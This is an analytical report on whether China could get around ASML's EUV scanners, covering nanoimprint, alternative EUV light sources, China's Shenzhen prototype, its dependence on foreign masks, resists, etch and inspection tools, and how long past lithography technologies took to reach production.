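Dual damascene wiring is a partial exception, because one imprint replaces two exposures even on a coarse layer. The imprint also fixes the via's position relative to its wire, since both shapes are on the same template. The chipmaker still has to align the pair with the wires below, and then align the next layer up with the new wires. For a fab with plenty of scanners, the main benefit would be fewer processing steps and better contact between vias and wires.

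Dense holes are another candidate for imprint. At SPIE's 2025 conference, engineers from DNP, Canon and the memory maker Micron presented a study of imprinting holes at intermediate pitches. They examined which shapes and pitches cause difficulty, and discussed the problem of alignment on advanced devices and a new way to make the templates. Template damage from particles would still be a problem even if only one layer were imprinted. At the same conference, engineers from Kioxia and Canon said they had studied several ways to control dust on the wafer.

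No one has yet announced a processor with imprinted critical layers. A Chinese fab would also need an imprint machine that can align its patterns to within a few nanometres of those printed by the fab's ASML scanners, and Prinano has published no overlay figures for its own machine.

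## Would a new light source remove the need for ASML?

A Chinese fab that used nanoimprint, self-assembly or electron-beam cutting would still need DUV scanners for its other layers. A Chinese EUV scanner would make a bigger difference, because it could print SMIC's tightest wires in one exposure, without spacers. Many of China's EUV announcements concern the light source, the part that held ASML back for years. Several methods of producing EUV light seem feasible, but a scanner needs much more than a light source, and China's harder problem is probably the mirrors.

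### How ASML makes EUV light

ASML gets its EUV light from a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Tin suits the purpose because its ions emit strongly near 13.5 nm, a wavelength that mirrors made of molybdenum and silicon layers reflect well. ASML describes the process:

1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres a second. At 50,000 droplets a second, each one flies 1.4 mm behind the last.
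2. A weak laser pulse flattens the droplet into a disc.
3. A much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, which emits EUV light.

A large curved mirror, called the collector, gathers part of this light and directs it into the scanner. The machine also needs a flow of hydrogen to keep the tin from coating nearby surfaces. TRUMPF, the German firm that supplies the lasers, says the hydrogen has helped raise the share of time the source is available.

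ASML's *Our business strategy* reports that the first prototype source delivered 1 W in 2010, far too little for production. It reports that ASML reached 250 W in 2018, enough to print 125 wafers an hour, and that chipmakers began volume production that year. The strongest source now in industrial use delivers 600 W (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*).

ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W source in April 2025, partly by raising the droplet rate to 100,000 a second. Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on the source, said in an interview reposted on SemiWiki that the system met the same requirements as it would at a customer's fab. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, the source should be ready for mass production by 2030, in scanners that print 330 wafers an hour.

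These figures are for EUV light. The lasers that generate it need far more power, up to 40 kW according to heise online. James says a commercial source needs a conversion efficiency (the share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV light) of 5.5%. At that rate, a 40 kW laser would produce 2,200 W of EUV light at the plasma. Much of this never reaches the scanner, because the collector misses some and absorbs some of the rest. A power figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers state where they measured it.

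### Other plasma sources

A source can also heat the tin with electricity. In a discharge-produced plasma, a pulse of very high current passes through tin vapour between two electrodes. The current's magnetic field squeezes the vapour into a narrow column and heats it until it emits EUV light. Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology works on a version in which a laser helps start the discharge. James reports that this version has reached about 100 W, but does not say where the group measured the power or how long the source ran.

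This method avoids the huge laser, but the electrodes sit close to the plasma, so they wear away and shed debris. ASML considered the alternatives before choosing laser-produced plasma, which promised less downtime for maintenance and more room to increase the power.

A second Chinese team also uses tin and a laser, but its laser is solid-state, which can be more compact than ASML's carbon dioxide laser. The team's leader, Lin Nan, worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021. According to James, the team has measured a conversion efficiency of 3.42%. This is well over half the commercial requirement, but efficiency alone does not show that the source can produce hundreds of watts or run for months.

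Langdao Silex, the Shanghai startup that showed a prototype source in October 2026, also uses laser-produced plasma. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces the company to a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) gives the company's specifications as a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running. The company does not state where it measured the output, and EconoTimes could not confirm that the machine on display was the model with these specifications. Langdao estimates that mass production of the source alone will take three to five years.

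### Free-electron lasers

A free-electron laser makes EUV light without tin. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swing from side to side and emit light. Its wavelength is

wavelength = (magnet period / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here γ is the electron's total energy divided by its energy at rest (0.511 MeV), and K measures how strongly the magnets bend its path. With a magnet period of 3 cm and K = 1, a wavelength of 13.5 nm requires an electron energy of about 660 MeV.

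At first the electrons emit out of step, so their waves partly cancel and N electrons give about N times the power of one. But the light pushes on the electrons and gathers them into thin slices, one wavelength apart. The slices emit in step, and the power grows roughly with N². Free-electron lasers already produce EUV light this way for research, including at FLASH in Hamburg, but their average power is far below the hundreds of watts that chip production requires.

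xLight, a Californian company founded in 2021, wants to close that gap. In June 2026 it finalized a $150 million award from the US government to build a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*. LaPedus (2026), in *The Latest News In Lithography*, describes the technology as still in research and development. Its promise of four times the power of today's sources is therefore a design target.

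*XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (van Gerven, 2025) describes a single laser that would stand outside the fab and supply twenty or more scanners. At 600 W each, twenty scanners would need 12 kW of light. A free-electron laser typically turns about a thousandth of its electron beam's power into light, so the beam would have to carry about 12 MW. Many designs therefore recover energy from the used electrons. If the laser broke down, all twenty scanners would stop, so a fab would probably want a spare accelerator.

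xLight's plan would not make ASML unnecessary, because the light still has to go into ASML's scanners. ASML is even giving xLight basic support. For China, a free-electron laser would replace ASML's source but leave the rest of the machine to build.

### Microbunching in a storage ring

A free-electron laser normally uses each bunch of electrons once. In a storage ring, the same electrons circulate millions of times, which could give steadier output for less energy. But the bunches in existing rings are millimetres long, so the electrons emit EUV light out of step. Steady-state microbunching, which researchers at Tsinghua University are developing, would use a laser to hold the electrons in far shorter bunches and restore the bunches on every lap.

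*Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling* (2024) aims for at least a kilowatt of EUV light and says the electron bunches must shrink to nanometres. *Theoretical and Experimental Studies on Steady-state Microbunching* (2022) puts this reduction at six orders of magnitude.

The required length follows from how waves add up. For a bell-shaped bunch with a standard deviation of σ, the share of the ideal in-step power that remains is

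exp(−(2πσ / wavelength)²)

At 13.5 nm, an electron bunch with σ = 3 nm emits 14% of the ideal power, and one twice as long emits 0.04%. The ring therefore has to control bunch length to within a few nanometres over laps of more than 100 metres.

In 2021 a team that included Tsinghua researchers tested the mechanism at a storage ring in Berlin. They used a 1,064 nm laser to shape the electrons, which still emitted light in step after a full lap. The experiment measured the basic effect, but the team did not maintain the microbunches lap after lap or produce EUV light. The kilowatt figures come from calculations, and recent work such as *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (2025) is still about how to arrange the ring's magnets. James says the planned ring would be 100–150 metres around and calls it an academic project.

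### How much power would China need?

With a 250 W source, ASML's scanner printed 125 wafers an hour, which works out to 2 W of source power for each hourly wafer. The planned 1,000 W scanner will need about 3 W, partly because finer patterns take a higher dose of light. The table uses 3 W and assumes that the developers measured their power at the scanner's entrance and that the scanner is as good as ASML's.

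| Source | EUV power | Basis of the figure | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's strongest in use | 600 W | Industrial operation | 200 |
| Harbin | About 100 W | Reported laboratory result | 33 |
| Langdao | Over 15 W | Company specification | 5 |
| Tsinghua's ring | 1,000 W | Calculation | 330 |

A sanctioned state might accept a scanner that printed only 33 wafers an hour, though a commercial chipmaker would reject it. Huawei might need 100,000 wafers in 2026. If each took 20 EUV exposures, seven such scanners running nonstop could print them all in a year. Even a 15 W source could expose the 600 wafers of a small military order in 100 days.

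China therefore does not need a light source as powerful as ASML's to make small quantities of chips for strategic uses, or even to make chips in volume at high cost. If the Harbin figure is accurate and the source can run reliably, power is no longer the main obstacle.

### From a source to a scanner

In an EUV scanner, the light reflects off about ten mirrors and the mask, and some is lost each time. Eleven reflections leave 2% of the light if every surface reflects 70%, but only 0.4% if every surface reflects 60%. A Chinese scanner with the poorer mirrors would need more than five times the source power to print as fast, so with the Harbin source it would print about six wafers an hour instead of 33.

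Shape matters as much as reflectivity. A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path by twice the bump's height, since the light travels to the surface and back. Suppose that the last six mirrors, which form the image on the wafer, may together distort the light by a fiftieth of its wavelength, or 0.27 nm. If their errors are independent, each mirror's surface can deviate by only

0.27 / (2 × √6) = 0.055 nm

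A silicon atom is about 0.2 nm across. Mirror makers must hold this accuracy, on average, over mirrors tens of centimetres wide, then coat them with many layers, each a few nanometres thick, without distorting the shape. ASML says the mirrors it developed with the German firm Zeiss have more than 100 layers.

The mirrors must also keep their shape as they heat up. A mirror that reflects 70% of a 600 W beam absorbs the other 180 W and expands. Traces of tin or carbon on its surface reduce its reflectivity. The mask and the wafer move through the vacuum on separate stages. The mask travels four times as fast as the wafer, and any error in matching their movements blurs or shifts the pattern. The fab also needs reflective masks with almost no defects and a resist that responds to EUV light.

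China has not yet mastered the optics even for DUV. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that China's leading domestic DUV scanner uses Zeiss lenses of a kind that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If China could make good enough lenses itself, it would have little reason to put foreign ones in a machine meant to end its dependence on ASML. DUV lenses are, however, very different from EUV mirrors.

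### Shorter wavelengths

Some researchers want to go beyond EUV to wavelengths near 6.7 nm. This would halve the smallest half-pitch, from about 13 nm to 6.5 nm by the Rayleigh formula, if the optics collected the same cone of light.

Shortening the wavelength to 6.7 nm would make nearly every other part of the machine harder to build. The layer pairs in a mirror have to be about half a wavelength thick, so they would shrink from nearly 7 nm to 3.4 nm. The permitted error in each mirror's shape would also halve. Mirrors for 6.7 nm reflect a narrower range of wavelengths, which wastes more of the plasma's light. Tin is also no longer the best fuel at this wavelength, so researchers have turned to metals such as gadolinium.

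Resists are another difficulty. A photon at 6.7 nm carries twice the energy of one at 13.5 nm, so the same dose contains half as many photons and the shot noise is worse. Many materials also absorb less light at the shorter wavelength, so chemists would need to develop new resists.

A free-electron laser could supply the light, because its wavelength depends on the electrons' energy. In the earlier example, raising the energy from 660 to about 940 MeV would shorten the wavelength to 6.7 nm. *High-power beyond extreme ultraviolet FEL radiation with flexible polarization at SHINE* (2026) studies this possibility for an X-ray laser facility in Shanghai. But China has little reason to take on the extra difficulty now. Ordinary EUV light already prints finer lines than SMIC's tightest wires, and nobody has built a production scanner for 6.7 nm.

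### X-rays

At wavelengths of about 1 nm, layered mirrors that face the light almost head-on no longer work well. The older form of X-ray lithography did without them. IBM and several Japanese firms worked on it in the 1980s and 1990s, using a mask that cast a shadow directly on the wafer. The light spreads as it crosses the gap between them, by roughly

blur = √(wavelength × gap)

With a wavelength of 1 nm and a gap of 10 micrometres between the mask and the wafer, the blur is 100 nm. Reducing it to 12 nm would take a gap of about 0.14 micrometres, so the mask would almost touch the wafer. As with a nanoimprint template, the mask's pattern would have to be full size, and dust could damage it.

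Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had printed features 12 nm wide with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It raised $100 million and plans to start making chips in its own US factories in 2028. Substrate published images of patterned resist, but it did not disclose the wavelength or explain how its optics avoid the old problems.

Substrate's images support a claim about resolution, but its figures for overlay and cost come only from the company, and it has not announced a working processor. If Substrate succeeds, it will show that chipmakers can work without ASML's scanners. A sanctioned state would still have to reproduce a method whose central details are secret.

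### China's EUV prototype

China's most serious attempt to replace ASML is a prototype that former ASML engineers built, and it follows ASML's own approach. Potkin reported in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* (Reuters, December 2025) that they completed it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The report relies mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project.

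The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team first tried to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, but then made the prototype many times larger to increase its power. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics worked out how to bring the light into the optical system, but the optics still need major improvement. Potkin's sources say a main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machine is that optics like those from Zeiss are hard to get.

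Many of the parts are foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines, buys others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble EUV and DUV parts, while a camera at each desk records the work. James mentions separate reports of a prototype built around an intercepted light source from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary. That machine has not produced anything either.

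Salvaged parts can help engineers learn how a machine works, but they cannot supply a production line. China would need a steady supply of mirrors, stages and sensors to build even the seven slow scanners in the earlier example. The former ASML staff may matter more than the parts, since they know which designs failed as well as which worked. Potkin's sources say reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without those staff.

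The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Either date would be fast compared with ASML, which built its first working prototype in 2001 and whose EUV machines made their first commercial chips in 2019. China can copy a design that works, but according to TrendForce, UBS analysts still think it is unlikely to develop EUV tools within the next decade. A few working chips in 2030 would be consistent with that forecast if UBS means machines ready for production.

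Later reports describe little progress. In August 2026 James wrote that the prototype had not exposed a wafer, a stronger claim than Potkin's that it had made no working chips. That autumn Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). By late October no public report had described a chip made by the Shenzhen machine or given the machine's resolution, overlay or speed. The project is secret, so it may be further along than these reports suggest.

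## What besides the exposure tool would a sanctioned state still need?

Even if the Shenzhen prototype worked perfectly, it would perform only one of the steps between a circuit design and a finished layer. The fab would also need software, masks, chemicals and several other kinds of machine, most of which China imports. The lowest wires in SMIC's N+3 process, at a pitch of 32.5 nm, depend on all of them.

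### From design file to mask

A chip layer begins as a computer file, which designers draw with software from firms such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A scanner blurs fine detail, so corners come out round and lines short. Optical proximity correction (OPC) software predicts these errors and changes the shapes on the mask to compensate. Engineers fit its model to their own scanner and resist by printing and measuring test patterns. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, from early 2023, notes that US engineers develop OPC software.

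China has its own design-software firms, such as Empyrean. But James reports that the state is redirecting its latest chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, towards design software and lithography, which suggests it considers both weak. Software should still be easier to replace than a scanner. It needs no rare parts, and a sanctioned fab can keep using the copies it has.

The mask starts as a blank, a very flat quartz plate with an opaque film. Two Japanese firms, Hoya and Shin-Etsu, supply more than 90% of blanks, according to Tiger Brokers' *Beyond Lithography Machines*, an investor commentary. An electron-beam writer then draws the pattern. A stock-exchange filing by Longtu Photomask, a Shenzhen mask maker, reports that only a few companies, such as JEOL and NuFlare of Japan, make suitable writers (*关于深圳市龙图光罩股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复*, 2026). According to the filing, delivery takes 12–18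 months, and installation and tuning bring the total to more than two years.

About 10% of the masks China's chip industry uses are domestic, according to *掩膜版*, a report from the broker Dongguan Securities (刘, 2026). Longtu Photomask adds that very few Chinese firms can make masks for processes below 28 nm. Both claims probably understate SMIC's position, because it makes its most advanced masks itself. Its dependence on the imported machines in its mask shop is more serious.

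Mask writers are hard to copy, but a fab needs few of them. At ten hours per mask, one writer could make a set of 80 in about five weeks. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes machines like Zhejiang University's Xizhi as suitable for making masks. With a 20 nA beam and a dose of 100 µC/cm², such a machine would need about four days to write a mask with half its area exposed, or most of a year for all 80. That pace might be acceptable for a single military chip, if the machine could place the patterns accurately enough.

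Inspection tools, mainly from KLA of the United States and Lasertec of Japan, then compare the mask with the design. A repair tool removes stray film and fills in gaps. Advanced inspection tools would be nearly as hard to build as mask writers, though both are simpler than an EUV scanner.

### Why imprint needs a better template

A scanner shrinks the mask's pattern fourfold, but an imprint template prints at full size. The table shows the effect for SMIC's 32.5 nm wires. The last column ignores optical blur, which keeps many small mask flaws from printing.

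| Method | Pitch on the mask or template | Flaw that causes a 5 nm error on the wafer |
|---|---|---|
| DUV with quadruple patterning | 520 nm | 20 nm |
| EUV | 130 nm | 20 nm |
| Nanoimprint | 32.5 nm | 5 nm |

DUV masks are the easiest to make because the scanner prints only every fourth line and spacers add the rest. A chipmaker that switched to imprint would need patterns 16 times finer than those on its present masks for this layer, because the template shop would take over some of the work now done by the spacers and the scanner's lens.

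Templates are also harder to inspect than masks. Optical tools struggle with them because each inspection pixel must be a quarter as wide, although the number of pixels is about the same because a template's patterned area is a sixteenth of a mask's. Template features must also be placed more accurately. Longtu Photomask needs tools that measure the positions of mask features to within 0.7 nm. An error of that size on a mask shrinks to less than 0.2 nm on the wafer, but on a template it remains 0.7 nm.

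The smaller area cuts the time to write a template to about six hours with the same 20 nA beam. But a Chinese imprint maker such as Prinano would still need a partner to do what DNP does for Canon, including copying and checking thousands of templates.

EUV masks still carry the pattern at four times its printed size, but they have to reflect light. Their blanks have dozens of thin layers, and a small bump underneath can spoil the pattern. Lasertec has a near-monopoly on inspecting them, according to The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned online guide.

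### Resists and tracks

A machine called a track spins resist onto the wafer and bakes it before exposure, then develops the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron has 91% of the market for these machines, according to *The Machine Behind AI*. China's main maker is Kingsemi, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026). But *China Semicap*, by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Bernstein, estimates that Chinese firms supply only a low single-digit percentage of the tracks that China buys. Their share for scanners is about as low.

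A track should be much easier to replace than a scanner, because it has no lenses and does not have to align one layer with another. Domestic suppliers' low share of the track market probably reflects fabs' caution more than technical difficulty. A small change in baking temperature can alter line widths across the wafer, so a fab has little reason to switch while it can still buy from Tokyo Electron.

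Resists are also mostly Japanese. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) puts Japan's share at over 70% for resists in general and 95% for EUV resists. China could meet only about 5% of its demand for the resists that older 248 nm scanners use. In March 2026 TrendForce reported that one Chinese supplier, Nata, had capacity for 50 tonnes a year of the 193 nm resist that immersion scanners need.

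If each coat takes 2 millilitres of resist, Huawei's 100,000 wafers would need about 20 tonnes a year, even with 100 coats per wafer, so fifty tonnes would be more than enough. It is unclear whether Nata's resist is good enough for the densest layers. SemiAnalysis explains that suppliers often tune each resist with the customer for a particular process and feature size. Liao's *Inside China’s Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up* describes a long series of laboratory trials, pilot runs and validation inside the fab before a material reaches regular supply. Ma's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026) quotes sources from Chinese chipmakers on "significant progress" but gives no figures for advanced resists.

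Resists are easier to replace than scanners, but losing access to them would disrupt production sooner. A scanner can run for years with maintenance, while many advanced resists keep for only about a year, so a fab cannot stockpile them for long.

### Etch and deposition

The leading suppliers of etching and deposition machines are the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron. China's strongest firms are Naura and AMEC, which together account for 95% of Chinese-made dry etching tools, according to Lin and colleagues.

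Estimates of China's position depend on what analysts count. The table takes its world market shares from *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Equipment, 2025 | Domestic share in China, Bernstein | Domestic share in China, industry association | Chinese firms' world share, CSET |
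|---|---|---|---|
| Etch | 31% (dry etch) | Over 40% | 10.2% (with cleaning) |
| Deposition | 27% | Over 40% | 9.8% |
| Inspection and metrology | 10% | 25% (metrology) | – |
| Lithography | Low single digits | 18% | 0.2% |

*中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the gap between the first two columns. Domestic machines made up about 23% of the value of China's equipment purchases in 2025, but 35% of the machines installed in its fabs. The industry association's overall figure is also 35%, although James describes it as a share of purchases. A count of machines gives a cheap packaging tool as much weight as an immersion scanner, so the value figures are a better guide to what China can replace.

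Etch and deposition are easier to replace than lithography, but an average for deposition obscures China's weakness in atomic layer deposition. China's present way of avoiding EUV relies on spacers, which need a film of equal thickness on the tops and sides of the mandrels. Chipmakers usually grow this film by atomic layer deposition, one atomic layer at a time. In 2024 Chinese firms had less than 1% of the world market for the machines that do this, according to CSET's earlier analysis.

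AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). This is good evidence that its machines are reliable, but the figure covers many kinds of chip, so purchases by advanced fabs are more informative. Lin and colleagues found that Lam's sales in China rose 36% in 2025, while Applied Materials' fell 12% and Tokyo Electron's fell 20%. They think this was mainly because most of the new demand came from advanced logic, where Lam's share is higher. China's best fabs therefore bought more American etching machines while they were still able to.

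### Checking the wafer

After exposure and etching, engineers measure overlay and line width and look for defects. KLA leads in inspection. A wafer has room for about 180 trillion squares 20 nm wide, far too many to check with an electron microscope, so fabs rely mainly on optical tools that must pick out the faint signals of defects from a dense pattern.

Bernstein's 10% figure for domestic share covers all inspection and measurement tools, including simple ones for film thickness. Yole Group, a French market-research firm, says China still depends on foreign vendors for high-end machines. These are probably the hardest tools to replace after scanners and mask writers. A fab with slow tools can cope by measuring fewer wafers, but it will find problems later and scrap more wafers as a result.

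### What each route changes

The next table compares each route with DUV multipatterning, but only for the layer that the new method patterns. Most of the chip's other layers would still need DUV scanners and ordinary masks. In the table, "electron beam" means drawing the whole layer with the beam, not just the cuts.

| Dependency | Imprint | Electron beam | Self-assembly | New EUV source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
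| DUV scanner | Removes | Removes | Keeps | Removes |
| New exposure machine | Adds | Adds | – | Adds an EUV scanner |
| Correction software | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Masks or templates | Adds full-size templates | Removes | Keeps, perhaps fewer | Adds reflective masks |
| Mask writing and inspection | Keeps, with finer features | Removes | Keeps | Keeps, and adds EUV inspection |
| New resist or polymer | Adds | Adds | Adds | Adds |
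| Coating and developing track | Mostly removes | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Spacer deposition | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Etch | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Wafer inspection and overlay | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, with harder inspection | Keeps |
| Process recipes | Adds | Adds | Adds | Adds |

All four routes could let the fab skip its spacer steps, which would make China's weakness in atomic layer deposition matter less. With imprint, the template maker may still need spacers for the finest patterns. Imprint also largely does without tracks, because the machine prints its own resist and nothing needs developing, though a track may still coat the layer underneath. Electron beams remove the most dependencies but are the slowest route. All four routes still require etching and wafer inspection.

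### Recipes and practice

A sanctioned state that owned every machine would still need the recipes for making good chips with them. An advanced process has roughly a thousand steps, and each has a recipe that sets quantities such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time. The recipes depend on each other. For example, a new resist may leave slightly wider lines, so engineers must change the etch that follows, which may affect how well the next film sticks. Longtu Photomask attributes its mask-making know-how to more than ten thousand trials.

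Engineers need many wafers to learn which process changes raise yield. Suppose a new recipe raises the yield of a large processor from 20% to 22%. To distinguish that gain from chance at about two standard deviations, a fab needs roughly 3,300 dies made with each recipe, or 37 wafers at 90 dies per wafer. One comparison therefore takes about 74 wafers. A military programme that made only 600 wafers could run eight such tests in total, while a fab making 30,000 wafers a month could run about 400 every month. Test structures and partly processed wafers give quicker results, but engineers at the larger fab still learn much faster. A wafer can also take three months to pass through the whole process, which makes every full test slow.

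Toolmakers carry much of this experience from one customer to another. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that, before US controls tightened in October 2022, foreign suppliers trained Chinese customers and helped them plan factories and fix problems on advanced production lines. Industry sources told CSIS that some suppliers also developed advanced processes under contract for Chinese clients.

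Chinese firms are trying to build similar partnerships at home. CSET reports that Hwatsing, which makes wafer-polishing machines, improves its tools with help from SMIC and other fabs that use them. But replacing foreign tools takes a lot of work. CSIS says the Chinese memory maker YMTC began removing American equipment from its supply chain in 2019, an effort that occupied more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers.

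Most of what SMIC has learned about transistors, wiring and polishing would carry over to a process with a new exposure tool, but it would have to relearn how to make the layers that the tool prints and how to run the steps around them. A state without an advanced fab would have to learn the whole process.

### Would the chokepoint only move?

Removing the need for EUV would not free China from foreign suppliers, because fabs need every step to work. A domestic etching machine cannot make up for a missing inspection tool. Chinese toolmakers also have foreign suppliers. *The Machine Behind AI* reports that one Swiss company, VAT, has 75% of the market for the vacuum valves that etching and deposition machines need. Chinese toolmakers have record orders stretching into 2027, but component shortages could delay deliveries (Li, 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*).

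China already has some strength in etch and deposition tools. Its toolmakers are growing fast and have large customers at home. Market data may understate their progress, because CSET's figures leave out tools that a conglomerate develops only for its own use, as Huawei may be doing. But in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and Empyrean called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", James reports. Strength in etching also does little for inspection, mask writing or resists, where the new dependencies would be greatest.

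SMIC already makes AI chips with this equipment, much of it foreign, which is a larger problem for the idea of a moving chokepoint. Lam's machines and Japanese resists do not limit China's output while their makers continue to supply them. They would become chokepoints only if governments cut off sales and servicing. That would require more countries to cooperate, because ASML is the only seller of EUV scanners, whereas etching machines come from several American and Japanese firms. Between 2018 and 2024, Tokyo Electron's sales in China grew by 25% a year, compared with 15% for Lam and 12% for Applied Materials. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to Chinese fabs' preference for replacing American tools first, even with other foreign ones.

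The remaining dependencies would therefore be real, but they would not last as long as the one on ASML. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the domestic share of China's equipment market at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% by 2030. At that rate, China would still import most of its equipment by value in 2030. If foreign suppliers cut China off before then, shortages of advanced inspection tools and resists would probably cause trouble first, while etching tools would be the easiest to replace.

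## How long does a lithography technology take to reach volume production?

Chipmakers have adopted two new ways of exposing wafers since 2000. Immersion DUV took about three years to go from its first images to production, and EUV took 33 years. Several rivals, some of which had looked more promising, never reached production.

### From first image to first product

The table gives dates for four technologies that got at least as far as a customer. The EUV dates come mainly from *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). The mask-writing dates are approximate and refer to IMS's machine.

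| Technology | First demonstration | First full-scale tool | First tool at a customer | First volume product | Demonstration to product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 2003 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 3 years |
| Multi-beam mask writing | 2011 | 2014 | 2016 | 2016 | 5 years |
| EUV | 1986 | By 2004 | 2006 (research centres), 2010 (chipmaker) | 2019 | 33 years |
| Nanoimprint | 1999 | By 2017 | 2017 | None announced | 27 years so far |

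According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the proposal to use pure water for immersion lithography came in 2001. ASML built its first immersion machine on an existing scanner platform and printed images with it in October 2003. Sixteen chipmakers tested the machine in the first half of 2004, according to Semiconductor Digest. By December 2004, TSMC had made working memory chips with a prototype (*TSMC Verifies Fully Functional 90 Nanometer Chips Using Immersion Lithography Tools*, 2004). In July 2006, ASML (2006) said it had shipped 20 immersion systems and that customers were already using one model in production.

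Immersion moved quickly because engineers were adding water to a machine that already worked. They could keep the lasers, the masks and much of the resist process. Mask writing was quick because IMS never had to reach the speed needed to pattern wafers.

EUV needed a new light source, mirrors, masks and resists. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT presented an early image in 1986 to an audience that doubted it was real. In 1997 Intel led the creation of EUV LLC, a consortium that aimed to have a machine ready for fabs in 2004. Toolmakers later promised production machines by 2009. VerWey writes that ASML began work on a prototype in 2001 and shipped its first two machines to research centres in 2006, but Reuters says the prototype was finished in 2001. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

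EUV's developers spent some of that time waiting for money and demand. The US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s, and chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash. Engineers also kept finding ways to extend DUV, which made EUV less urgent.

Nanoimprint has been close to production for a long time. In July 2017 Canon delivered an FPA-1200NZ2C nanoimprint tool to Toshiba Memory, now Kioxia, and said this would speed progress towards the first mass production of memory by imprint (Canon, 2017). That was nine years ago, and EUV took nine years to get from the first delivery of a tool to a chipmaker to the first products.

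### The contenders that never arrived

In 1997 SEMATECH, a US industry consortium, asked a task force which technology was most likely to succeed DUV. The task force ranked EUV fourth, behind proximity X-ray, electron projection and ion projection. Electron and ion projection send a broad beam of particles through a mask, instead of drawing the pattern as direct write does.

| Contender | Period of development | What stopped it |
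|---|---|---|
| 157 nm light | Late 1990s to about 2004 | Late lenses, masks and pellicles, and the success of immersion |
| Proximity X-ray | 1972 to 2001 | Full-size masks, and steady improvement in ordinary scanners |
| Electron projection | 1990s to 2005 | Low throughput, and masks that heated up and distorted |
| Ion projection | A leading candidate in 1997 | Low throughput, and large, expensive ion sources |

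The industry planned to introduce 157 nm light in 2007, but Intel dropped it in May 2003. The main problem was the calcium fluoride in the lenses, which bends light differently depending on its polarization. According to *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), even a stress-free crystal has this flaw, which engineers had blamed on stress. Lens makers could cancel the effect by combining crystals in two orientations, but each high-quality crystal took about three months to make, and the work fell 6–12 months behind.

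Schott Lithotec, which made the lenses, insisted that it could still deliver by 2007, but immersion already offered an easier alternative. Water shortens the wavelength of 193 nm light to about 134 nm, well below 157 nm. Hogan reports in *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink* that participants at an industry forum in January 2004 chose immersion as the most likely technology for 2007 and 2009.

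X-ray lithography got much further. Researchers at MIT made working devices with it in 1972, according to SemiAnalysis. In 1991 IBM received a storage ring to produce the X-rays, and Tech Monitor reported that IBM expected to use it for 256-megabit memory chips in about 1998. *Fabrication of 64-Mb DRAM using x-ray lithography* (Nash, Volkringer et al., 1995) describes memory chips whose gate layer IBM printed this way. The expected need for X-ray lithography never arose, because ordinary scanners kept improving. IBM and NTT eventually decided that they could not solve the mask problems, and Canon ended its own X-ray programme in 2001.

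Electron projection failed mainly on speed. ASML closed a joint venture to develop it in 2001, and Nikon gave up in 2005.

None of these methods failed for lack of resolution. Pease (2005), in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, notes that electron beams drew lines narrower than 100 nm in 1960 and a 10 nm feature in 1963. Chipmakers then spent many millions of dollars on electron-beam and X-ray programmes, mainly for their superior resolution. Printing very small features in a test is therefore poor evidence that a method will reach production.

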